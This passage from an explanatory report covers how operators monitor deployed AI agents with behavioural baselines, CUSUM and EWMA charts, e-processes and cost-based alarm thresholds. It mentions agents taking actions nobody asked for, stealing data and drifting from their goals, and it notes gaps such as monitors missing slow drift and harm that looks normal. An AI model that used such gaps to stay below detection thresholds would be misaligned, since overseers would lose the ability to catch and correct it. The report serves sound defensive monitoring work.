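The last option is to define normal by the agent's declared goal, as the MI9 framework does. This suits agents whose jobs change often. Help Net Security notes that a record of an agent opening a file shows only what the agent did, while its assignment helps to explain whether it had a reason. A baseline for "pay this invoice" might include reading the purchase order but not the personnel files. But a goal can be vague, and observers may not know how the agent has understood it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI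 Systems In Military Command and Control* describes a planning system that reorders its priorities. The system may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misreading the commander's intent, and the output looks the same in both cases.

For most companies, a separate baseline for each task type seems the best place to start, provided that the software that assigns the work, rather than the agent, labels each task. An agent that does only one job needs only one baseline. Fleet totals take little extra work to add.

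### Agents with no history

A new agent has no baseline, which is called the *cold start* problem. The usual advice is to collect data first, and AWS recommends two to four weeks. AWS gives no data to support that range, and the right length depends on how much work the agent does. In two weeks, the invoice agent completes 7,000 tasks. An agent with five tasks a day would complete only 70, too few to show what its rarest 1% of normal tasks look like. The invoice agent would need the full period even if it completed 7,000 tasks in one day, because one day's data would not cover both weekdays and weekends.

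Meanwhile, the company can take a baseline from the records of a similar agent or an earlier version. It can also test the agent repeatedly before release, which *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* proposes as a way to measure normal variation. Testers run the same task many times while keeping the model, tools, settings and starting memory fixed. This shows how much the agent's behaviour varies on that task, but not how much real tasks differ from one another.

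A system's specification can also help define its normal behaviour. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an agent's behaviour over a window such as 30 days with its documented properties, with a tolerance for each. If the documents promise a response within 200 milliseconds and the agent takes 220, the check reports a mismatch if the tolerance is less than 20 milliseconds. The researchers prove that this detects a secretly replaced model whenever at least one monitored property moves beyond its tolerance. The check misses a replacement that stays within every tolerance, so its usefulness depends on which properties are monitored.

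As the agent's own data arrives, it should gradually replace the borrowed data. A simple method is a weighted average:

baseline average = (n × own average + k × borrowed average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of tasks the agent has completed and k is the number of tasks the borrowed baseline counts for. Suppose k is 200, the borrowed average is 12 calls, and the new agent averages 15. After 50 tasks the baseline is 12.6, and after 1,000 tasks it is 14.5. A high k limits the effect of an unusual first week, but it also makes errors last longer if the borrowed baseline is a poor match.

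The company should also set stricter limits at first on what the agent may do, such as a low cap on payments and human approval for new suppliers. These limits don't depend on knowing what is normal. Lowering the anomaly threshold instead would help less, because scores from an uncertain baseline are unreliable and staff would get too many alarms. Once the baseline has passed its test on held-out days, the company can begin to relax the limits.

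### Work that is too varied or too brief

Some agents may never settle into a pattern. An AI research assistant might check a legal citation in the morning and write a program in the afternoon. Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of computing the models used varied widely between runs of the same task, especially in the general research benchmark. The smaller models were often as consistent as the larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways.

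An agent whose behaviour varies widely may still have a few steady signals. For example, it might change its mix of tools every hour but always use the same three databases and never send data outside the company. If a signal keeps raising alarms on ordinary held-out days, the operator should drop it or replace it with a narrower one. If no useful signal remains, fixed rules and limited permissions will protect the company better than a score.

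Another approach is to compare several runs of the same task by the same agent. *AgentSpy* (2026) looks for activity that appears in only some of the runs. When the model glm-5.3-flash checked citations, its third run included a web search it had not been asked to do. This method needs no record of the agent's past behaviour, but it multiplies the cost of running the agent, and an agent that moves money would have to make its extra runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment. It also can't detect unwanted behaviour that appears in every run.

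The operator can pool records from agents that exist only for seconds if they share a template, meaning the same model, instructions and tools. This doesn't work when another agent writes new instructions for each one.

### How well do organisations think they do this?

An Abnormal AI survey published in November 2026 found fewer baselines for agents than for user sign-ins. It covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Yet 87% of security teams described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively operational. The two figures are compatible because the second also covers baselines for people and other software.

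In a survey reported by Help Net Security, nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. The split may arise because some organisations have narrow, repetitive agents and others have open-ended ones, but respondents may also have had different ideas of what an effective baseline is. The survey asked for opinions and did not test any baselines.

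Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company announced a product that builds a behavioural baseline for each AI tool and agent. Abnormal AI's *The Full AI Security Suite from Abnormal* advertises a waiting list for another product, which inventories a customer's agents and is meant to ensure that they behave as intended. The survey is reasonable evidence that many security teams find the task hard, but its percentages deserve some caution.

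Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies struggle partly because they don't know which agents they have. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, found that 82% of organisations had AI agents they did not know about. Titus recommends listing every agent and giving each one an owner, who would then define what is normal for it.

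## How do many signals become one score that responds to a lasting change?

Even with a baseline for every signal, an operator must turn a dozen numbers per task into one decision. The usual approach is to combine the signals from each task, then add up the results over many tasks. Combining signals can hide a serious problem in one of them, and adding up results over time depends on statistical assumptions that the behavior of AI agents often violates.

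### A common scale

Kilobytes and tool calls can't be added together, so the signals first need a common unit. The simplest is the *z-score*, the calculation that produced the invoice agent's first anomaly score.

A single extreme value in the baseline can distort a z-score. Suppose nine baseline tasks took 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 60 calls. Their average is 17 and their standard deviation is 16, so a new task with 30 calls scores only 0.8. A *robust z-score* replaces the average with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median. The factor of 1.48 makes the two versions agree when the data follow a bell curve. Here the median is 12 and the median distance is 1, so the 30-call task scores 12. The robust version fails when more than half of the baseline values are identical, because the median distance is then zero. This happens with errors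 per task if most tasks have none.

A *rank-based p-value* avoids both problems by counting how many of the n baseline values are at least as high as the new value x:

p = (1 + number of baseline values ≥ x) / (n + 1)

If 27 of the invoice agent's 14,000 baseline tasks took 21 calls or more, a new task with 21 calls has a p-value of 0.002. This method works for any distribution, including the long-tailed ones typical of data sizes and call counts. But tasks with 60 and 600 calls get the same p-value if both exceed everything in the baseline.

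A short baseline doesn't contain enough data to set a strict threshold. *agentnorm*, a free software library for monitoring agents, displays a warning when a user with 75 recorded runs asks for a threshold that only one run in 500 should cross. It then sets the threshold at the highest recorded value, which will produce more false alarms than the user asked for.

### Sum, maximum or distance

Once the signals share a scale, the operator can add them up, take the largest, or compute the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between signals just as it does for activations. The invoice agent's tool calls and running time might have a correlation of 0.8, since more calls take longer. For two z-scores with correlation ρ, the squared distance is:

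D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both scores are 2, the squared distance is 1.6 / 0.36, or 4.4. This is just a long task. If the signals followed bell curves, about 11% of normal tasks would lie at least as far out. If the calls score 2 and the time scores −2, the squared distance is 14.4 / 0.36, or 40, which would happen about twice in a billion normal tasks. Perhaps most of the calls failed immediately, or the agent skipped a slow check. Neither the sum of the two scores, which is 0, nor the larger score, which is only 2, would raise an alarm.

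The distance is only as accurate as the estimated correlations. If the real correlation were 0.6, the squared distance for the odd task would be 20 instead of 40. Twenty signals have 190 correlations, which are hard to estimate accurately from a short baseline.

With independent signals, the choice depends on whether a problem affects one signal or all of them. The table compares two tasks measured with ten independent signals. The sum weights the signals equally and is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Each limit would produce a false alarm about once in 370 normal tasks.

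| Scores on the ten signals | Sum, limit 3.0 | Maximum, limit 3.6 | Squared distance, limit 26.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 6, nine at 0 | 1.9, no alarm | 6.0, alarm | 36, alarm |
| All ten at 1.2 | 3.8, alarm | 1.2, no alarm | 14.4, no alarm |

A model update might well shift every signal slightly, which favours the sum, while a theft of data might change only the amount sent out, which favours the maximum. The maximum needs a higher limit than a single signal does, because any of the ten signals could cross it by chance. At a limit of 3, there would be a false alarm about once in 37 tasks.

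*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes a monitor that keeps separate running scores for the agent's text, the model's uncertainty and the agent's actions, and bases its alarm on the largest. In the basic version, only 4 of the 43 numbers it tracks describe uncertainty, so averaging all 43 would dilute a change in those 4. In simulations, taking the maximum made more difference than the choice of forecasting model behind the scores. The benefit may not come from the uncertainty numbers, though, because removing them from four sets of real runs left accuracy unchanged.

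### The case against a single score

*agentnorm* does not merge its five detectors, which cover the amount of data returned, the order of calls, access to another customer's data, unfamiliar tools and the number of calls. The stated reason is that an operator who knows only that something is wrong can't tell whether to wake an engineer, revoke a password or ignore the alert. In its example of attempted data theft, four detectors raise alarms, for the wrong customer, a new tool, an unusual order of calls and far too much data. A merged score of, say, 9 would not show which detectors had raised alarms.

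Merging can also ruin a good detector by averaging it with a bad one. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* includes a test on ATBench, an outside collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. The monitor that accumulates evidence had an AUROC of 0.779 (0.5 is guessing), while a version of the Mahalanobis distance that looks at changes between steps scored 0.457. Equal mixtures of the two scored between 0.438 and 0.463, about the same as the Mahalanobis version alone.

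With weights learned from labelled failures, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.826 across eight datasets, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for its two component detectors. But on every dataset it caught fewer failures than the better component for that dataset, by an average of 14 percentage points. The combination is therefore a reasonable choice only for an operator who doesn't know which detector to trust.

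Defenders of a single score can reply that the operator can still keep the individual signals. An alert can read "6.0, mostly from data sent out", and if the score is the maximum across signals, the highest signal is automatically identified as the source. The operator can also let one severe signal trigger a response by itself.

The same work provides some evidence for letting a signal raise the alarm on its own. It added a check on the content of tool results to an existing monitor and tried three ways of combining them on 313 runs with corrupted content. When the new check could raise the alarm alone, detection rose from 27% to 58%, and the monitor lost none of its earlier detections. When the check shared a false-alarm allowance with the other signals, detection rose only to 45%. With a learned combination, detection rose from 21% to 32%, with 42 runs newly detected and 9 earlier detections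 lost.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because *agentnorm* also combines its signals. It flags a run if any of its five detectors crosses its own threshold, which is mathematically a maximum rather than an average. It can therefore miss a run in which every signal is slightly off, like the second row of the table. A sensible compromise would be to keep the detectors separate and add the Mahalanobis distance as one more. Each added detector uses up part of the tolerable number of false alarms, since five detectors that each flag 1% of normal runs will together flag nearly 5%.

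### Adding up small deviations

Combining signals does not show whether a change lasts. Suppose the company scores the invoice agent once an hour, and the scores are 0.2, 1.4, 1.1, 1.6, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.5. No single score is remarkable or reaches a threshold of 3, but seven in a row above zero is suspicious.

CUSUM captures this with a running sum S:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The rule subtracts a constant allowance, k, from every score. When nothing has changed, the scores average zero, so the subtraction pulls the sum down. The rule resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative. Without this reset, a year of normal work would leave a large negative sum, and the higher scores after a real change would have to offset it before anyone noticed. The table uses k = 0.5 and an alarm limit of 5.

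| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score z | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| EWMA | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

The sum passes 5 in the seventh hour. The best estimate of when the change began is the hour after the sum was last zero, which here is the second hour, so an investigator would know which logs to read first. The six scores from the second hour through the seventh average 1.4. The company would also run a second sum with the sign of z reversed to catch decreases, such as the drop in calls when an agent stops looking up purchase orders.

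The value of k should be half the size of the change that the operator most wants to catch, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains. Suppose a change moves the average score from 0 to δ and leaves the standard deviation at 1. For a score z, the logarithm of its likelihood after the change divided by its likelihood before is:

log ratio = δ(z − δ/2)

With δ = 1 this is z − 0.5, the amount CUSUM adds at each step, so scores above the halfway point count as evidence of a change and scores below it count against one. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, for a change of the size it is tuned to, CUSUM has the shortest detection delay of any rule with the same average run length when nothing is wrong.

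The EWMA in the table's last row averages the scores instead of adding them:

E = 0.2 × z + 0.8 × previous E

The latest score has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. Averaging shrinks the random variation, so E settles to a standard deviation of about 0.33. The limit of 1.0 is three times that, and E crosses it in the seventh hour too. An EWMA is easier to read than a CUSUM because it estimates the current level of the scores. But it has no reset, so a run of low scores can leave it below zero and delay the alarm when a rise begins.

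### How long until the alarm?

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for two-sided versions of these methods. Shewhart introduced the three-sigma chart. The CUSUM has k = 0.5 and a limit of 5. The EWMA has a weight of 0.2 and a limit of 0.98, which gives it the same average run length as the CUSUM when nothing has changed.

| Change in the average, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
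|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

For a change of one standard deviation, such as the invoice agent's move from 12 calls to 15, CUSUM needs about 10 tasks where the three-sigma chart needs 44. That is half an hour of work instead of two hours, with slightly fewer false alarms. Averaging tasks in groups of five before applying the three-sigma rule would help, but would still take about 22 tasks. (The upward-only sum in the hourly example has half the opportunities for a false alarm, so its run length with no change is about 930.)

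One false alarm per 465 tasks is still about one a day for this agent. Raising the CUSUM limit increases the time between false alarms roughly exponentially, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to the limit. Bourazas gives an approximation that implies a limit of about 8.5 would cut false alarms to one a month and increase the delay for the same change from about 10 tasks to 17.

CUSUM is slightly slower than the three-sigma chart to detect changes of three standard deviations or more, so factories often run both. A three-sigma chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and a limit of zero, so it is tuned to changes of six standard deviations.

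CUSUM can also start above zero, which is useful after an operator has fixed an agent and restarted it. If the fix has not worked, starting the sum at 2.5 instead of 0 cuts the average delay before an alarm from 10.4 observations to 6.35. The average run before a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430.

Neither method works well for detecting a change in spread when the average stays the same. For that, the textbook recommends a second CUSUM on the transformed score (√|z| − 0.822) / 0.349, with k = 0.25 and a limit of 6. It detects a 50% rise in the standard deviation after about 19 observations, while a simple limit on the same transformed score takes about 103.

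### Simple persistence rules

Some operators may prefer a rule they can explain in a sentence, such as "raise an alarm if four of the last five scores are beyond 1 on the same side of the average". The manufacturer Western Electric published this rule in a 1956 handbook, along with three others: one score beyond 3, two of the last three beyond 2 on the same side, and eight in a row on the same side. In the hourly example, the four-of-five rule raises an alarm in the sixth hour, before CUSUM and EWMA.

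The speed comes with more false alarms. When nothing has changed, using all four rules together reduces the average run length from 370 to about 92, or more than five false alarms a day for the invoice agent. The rules also don't account for the size of each deviation. If every score were 0.9, the four-of-five rule would never raise an alarm, while the CUSUM would pass 5 at the thirteenth score.

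One advantage of ignoring size is that a single extreme task can't keep the alarm on for long. With a CUSUM, a task of 60 calls, which has a z-score of 16, would lift the total from 0 to 15.5 and keep it above its limit for about 21 more ordinary tasks. The operator can cap each score at 3 before adding it, so that no single task can trigger the alarm from zero, and use a separate rule for extreme tasks.

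Accumulation of any kind also takes time. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compared a monitor that forecasts each step and accumulates the forecast errors to one that uses a Mahalanobis distance and has no memory. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when nine or more steps remained after a failure began, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer remained. The monitors differ in other ways too, but this pattern is what one would expect if memory were the cause. In an outside collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the first mistake, and neither monitor caught any of those. CUSUM has more observations to accumulate when it monitors a sequence of tasks than when it monitors the steps of one short task.

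### Why the published run lengths may not apply to agents

All the run lengths above assume that observations are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the operator knows the baseline exactly. All three assumptions can fail for AI agents.

Successive tasks often resemble each other. A supplier may send thirty similar invoices at once, or a slow database may cause retries all afternoon. Bourazas reports how this correlation affects a CUSUM with a nominal run length of 200 when nothing is wrong. If half of each deviation carries over to the next observation, the run length drops to 38. If the carry-over has the opposite sign, so that high values tend to follow low ones, the run length rises to 743.

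The standard remedy is to forecast each observation from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the forecast errors, which should be independent. But the forecast soon adapts to a lasting change, which makes the change harder to detect. If half of each deviation carries over to the next observation, a lasting change of one standard deviation in the observations shifts the errors by only about 0.58 of their own standard deviation. By Bourazas's approximation, a CUSUM with the usual settings would then need nearly 30 observations to detect the change instead of 10. A very slow change may barely affect the errors, and every monitor of this type tested in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* missed slow drift in an agent's goal.

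Long tails increase false alarms too. When SigmaXL, a seller of statistics software, simulated strongly skewed data, the run length before a false alarm fell from 370 to 161 for a CUSUM and to 55 for a three-sigma chart. The CUSUM is less affected because it depends less on single extreme values, which is another reason to prefer it for tool calls.

A baseline is also only an estimate. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a typical factory baseline of about 100 measurements gives a standard deviation at least 10% too low about one time in ten. By Bourazas's approximation, a 10% underestimate cuts the CUSUM's run length from 465 to about 195. The textbook suggests widening the limits to allow for this. In its example, an EWMA limit of 2.94 standard deviations becomes 3.38, which gives a 90% chance that false alarms will be at least as rare as intended. This error matters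 little for the invoice agent, which has 14,000 baseline tasks, but it does matter for an agent with only 100.

The larger problem is that the baseline may no longer describe the deployed system. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a monitor fitted to one model and moved to another raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. Refitting it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) says that a fixed baseline may also be inadequate for agents that learn or face inputs that adapt to them.

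For most operators, it is more practical to ignore the published tables and count the alarms that the whole calculation produces on held-out days, as they would when testing a baseline. The tasks should stay in their original order, because shuffling them would remove the dependence between them that causes the problem.

### Guarantees under continuous checking

A CUSUM that keeps running will eventually raise a false alarm. An operator who automates the shutdown of a system that customers depend on may want a stronger guarantee than a long average run length, such as a chance of at most 5% that a false alarm will *ever* shut the system down.

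Ordinary statistical tests no longer keep false alarms within their stated limit when someone repeats them after every task. The *agentnorm* simulations modelled an agent whose flag rate stayed at 1% over 10,000 runs. A standard test with a 5% error limit gave a false alarm in 4.3% of simulations when it ran once, at the end. When it ran after every task, 34.9% of simulations had at least one false alarm, because each test was another chance for one. An alarm designed for continuous checking gave a false alarm in 3.1% of simulations.

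Such alarms rest on the idea of a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that something has changed. The bets are fair if nothing has, so the gambler's wealth has no tendency to grow. A theorem by Jean Ville from 1939 states that, in that case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the alarm sounds at $20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth an *e-process*. (The general definition is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 under no change, whatever rule decides when to stop.)

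The gambler might bet that the rate of flagged runs has risen from 1% to 2%. Each flagged run doubles the gambler's wealth, and each unflagged run multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The bet is fair because 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. After 100 runs, the gambler would have about $12 with five flags, or about $25 with six, which is enough for an alarm.

A *conformal martingale* applies the same idea to scores of any shape. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game.) It expresses each new score as a rank u between 0 and 1 within a reference set. If nothing has changed, u averages ½, so this is a fair bet:

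new wealth = old wealth × (1 + η(u − ½))

The gambler chooses η before seeing the score. With η = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a rank of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. *WATCH* (2025) explains that the method tests whether the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. The observations don't have to follow a bell curve. Agents that are busier on Mondays fail this test even when they are behaving well, so the operator should remove such cycles from the data first.

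If new scores are added to the reference set, changed behaviour soon starts to look normal. A fixed reference set avoids this, but its sampling errors could make an unfair bet look fair. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method that offsets this risk by deducting a small amount on every bet.

Methods with these guarantees all take longer to detect a change that follows a long quiet period. While nothing changes, the gambler mostly loses. In the example of flagged runs, 5,000 normal runs would typically reduce $1 to less than a millionth of a dollar, which the gambler would have to win back after a real change. With *agentnorm*'s alarm, the median delay was 879 runs when the flagged rate doubled after 100 runs, and 2,724 runs when it doubled after 5,000.

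CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting its sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. The sum is the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, so each reset tops the wealth back up to $1. This keeps detection fast, but Ville's guarantee no longer holds. *E-detectors* (2022) extends this approach to data whose distribution is unknown. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the construction as one e-process for each possible moment of change. Each e-process starts with a new $1, so the method controls the average run length but not the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

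Liu and colleagues keep the stronger guarantee by dividing a single dollar among gamblers who start at different times. The gambler who starts just after the change has a tiny stake but has lost none of it during the quiet period. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and they prove that no method with this guarantee can avoid this growth. In their simulations, the average rose by one standard deviation after 4,000 quiet observations. Their method caught 90% of these changes within 72 observations, while the older method needed 245.

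An ordinary CUSUM with a limit of 5 and a known baseline would have detected that change in about 10 observations, but it would have raised eight or nine false alarms during the quiet period. The faster detection seems worth the false alarms when an alarm only increases logging or sends a message. The slower method makes more sense when an alarm triggers an action that would be disruptive if taken by mistake.

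### First uses on AI systems

Researchers have begun to try these methods on language models, with modest results. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used betting to stop a coding agent when it was likely to fail. The agent, which ran on the small model Ministral 3 8B, attempted 300 software repairs. The researchers used 180 to learn a yes-or-no warning sign from events such as repeated failed actions and tool errors, and tested it on the other 120.

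In that system, each step multiplies the wealth by about 1.07 if the warning sign is present and by about 0.77 if it is absent. The agent stops when the wealth reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed, and saved 34% of the text the model would have read and written. It also stopped 3 of the 22 runs (13.6%) that would have succeeded.

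The limit of 100 would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1% only if the researchers knew how often the warning sign appears in successful runs. They had to estimate this, and their settings allowed 10% of the successful training runs to exceed the estimate. The test included only 22 successes, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a related method on a question-answering model, using a limited number of human labels and a second model's judgements. From step 200, the researchers gave the model harder questions. Its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for an older method. False alarms stayed below the 15% target, but the model exceeded the permitted error rate for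 about 220 steps before the alarm.

A simpler method can sometimes do as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared e-processes with a single threshold set using labelled examples. Both methods used a second model's running estimate of whether an answer was correct or safe. On mathematics problems, the e-processes flagged somewhat more wrong answers, but the threshold flagged them earlier, about halfway through the answer. One e-process also exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two models when the limit was 5% or 10%. E-processes guarantee their error rate only if the bets are fair, and this one had to estimate fair bets from data.

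These tests involved single answers and conversations, which provide little history to accumulate, so they are weak evidence against accumulating signals over weeks of an agent's work. The quality of the signal mattered more than the method of turning it into an alarm. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the second model's estimate with the first model's own confidence in its words, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate near 30%, whichever method they used.

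## Where should the alarm thresholds be set?

Whichever method produces the score, the operator must choose the level at which an alarm goes off. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms, but it delays detection and misses more one-off harmful events. The table shows this trade-off for the invoice agent and its 500 tasks a day. It assumes that the scores of normal and harmful tasks each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with averages of 0 and 3 respectively, and that only high scores trigger an alarm.

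| Threshold | False alarms | Chance of missing one harmful task | Average delay if every task becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 a day | 16% | 1.2 tasks |
| 3 | 2 every three days | 50% | 2 tasks |
| 4 | 1 every 63 days | 84% | 6.3 tasks |

The company has only one chance to catch a one-off forged payment, so a threshold of 4 would usually miss it. If every task has become harmful, the same threshold would raise an alarm after only about six tasks. Improving all three columns at once requires a better signal. If harmful tasks scored 5 on average, a threshold of 4 would miss 16% of them and still give one false alarm every two months.

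### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a larger company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but 1% of 99,990 sessions is about 1,000 false alarms a day, against 9.5 true ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. In general:

share of alarms that are true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

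Here p is the share of sessions that are harmful (the *base rate*), d is the share of harmful sessions that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. Raising d hardly increases the share of alarms that are true. A detector that caught all ten harmful sessions would still raise about 1,010 alarms, and only ten would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to fall to about 9.5 a day, which means cutting f from 1% to about 0.01%.

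Axelsson makes this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is 99% accurate. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. He then considers a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. The anomaly detectors whose results he could find had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

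Those detectors are now more than 25 years old, but the problem remains. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the security team of a US supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. The nine-person team received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, some of which software handled automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks. Another 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% were attacks that failed. The network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period, so a lower threshold would not have helped with those.

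Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of harm than a single alarm. In the 100,000-session example, one alarm raises the odds that a session is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If an agent that has gone wrong stays wrong, and false alarms are independent, a second alarm from the same agent multiplies the odds by 95 again and makes harm about 47% likely. Axelsson concedes that his scenario fits less well when an intruder leaves many traces over time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. But false alarms from one agent are often not independent, and waiting for a second alarm doesn't help when the harm happens only once.

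### What each mistake costs

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having if the response to an alarm is cheap. Let p now stand for the probability that a particular session is harmful, given its score. If the operator pauses an agent that was doing nothing wrong, the mistake costs C(false). If the operator does nothing and the session is harmful, that mistake costs C(missed). In the simplest version, correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C(false), and the expected cost of not acting is p × C(missed). Acting is cheaper when:

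(1 − p) × C(false) < p × C(missed)

Solving for p gives the cost rule:

p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(missed))

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version, in which correct decisions can also have costs. If a pause costs $200 and a missed event costs $100,000, the operator should pause the agent when the probability of harm exceeds 200 / 100,200, or 0.2%, so even an agent that is 99.7% likely to be harmless should be paused. In a similar example from Elkan, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

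By this rule, the detector with 1,000 false alarms a day is worth using, because about 0.94% of its alarms are true, well above the 0.2% limit. Each day, pausing after every alarm would waste $200,000 on false alarms but prevent up to $950,000 of damage. If each alarm led to a $2,000 investigation instead, the limit would rise to about 2%, and the alarms would no longer be worth answering.

The cost of a missed event also varies from task to task. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the amount of the transaction. If the invoice company set its threshold the same way and each pause cost $200, it would pause at a 0.2% probability of fraud for a $100,000 invoice, 4.4% for a $4,310 invoice, and 33% for a $400 invoice.

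Late detection makes a response less valuable. Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, therefore add the damage already done to the cost of a successful detection. If half of the $100,000 loss has happened by the time the agent stops, the limit for a $200 pause doubles to 0.4%. They also point out that some real attacks aren't worth responding to. On their scale, a simple network scan does 2 units of damage but costs 5 to respond to, so the operator should just log it.

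The best setting also depends on how common attacks are. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated the best setting for a detector with several options, assuming that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the same ratio as the $100,000 loss to the $200 pause. If more than 0.71% of attempts to use the system were intrusions, the operator should treat every attempt as one, even without an alarm. If fewer than about one in 15 million were, the operator should ignore the alarms. A simulated air force network fell between these limits, with 43 intrusions in 660,000 sessions a day. The best setting there caught 72% of intrusions and wrongly flagged 0.015% of other sessions, producing about 31 true alarms and 99 false ones a day.

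### Low thresholds for cheap responses

To convert the cost rule's probability into an anomaly score, the operator needs to know how much more often a given score occurs in harmful sessions than in normal ones. With the bell curves assumed for the first table, that ratio is e^(3s − 4.5) for a score of s. When one session in 10,000 is harmful, a $200 pause is worthwhile once the ratio reaches 20, which happens at a score of 2.5.

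The next table repeats the calculation for other responses, again with 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful. It assumes that each response prevents the full $100,000 loss if it comes in time.

| Response | Cost of a mistake | Act above this probability | Score threshold | False alarms a day | Harmful sessions caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an action for a second automatic check | $2 | 0.002% | 1.0 | 16,800 | 9.8 |
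| Pause the agent until someone looks | $200 | 0.2% | 2.5 | 620 | 6.9 |
| Shut down the whole service | $50,000 | 33% | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A hold that costs $2 is worth applying to one session in six, because the action simply goes ahead a little later if nothing is wrong. A shutdown interrupts customers and may leave work half finished, so it needs much stronger evidence. A single threshold for all responses would make the company either shut down far too often or hold far too little. (A false alarm can also harm someone outside the company, such as a wrongly flagged customer, and this belongs in the cost.)

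The calculation depends on how harmful sessions score, which operators rarely know. They may have seen only a few, and some harm, like the forged invoice, looks entirely normal. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, the cost rule gives the right threshold only if the model is calibrated and the data is representative. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that, for example, 1% of the sessions it gives a 1% probability of harm are harmful. When a model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan suggests finding the best threshold by experiment.

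A probability from a detector's developer can be especially misleading because harmful sessions may be much rarer in deployment than in the training data. Suppose half of the training sessions were harmful, and the detector gives a new session a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. In a deployment where only one session in 10,000 is harmful, the same result corresponds to odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. Under the cost rule, that is too low to justify even a $200 pause.

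### A thousand agents

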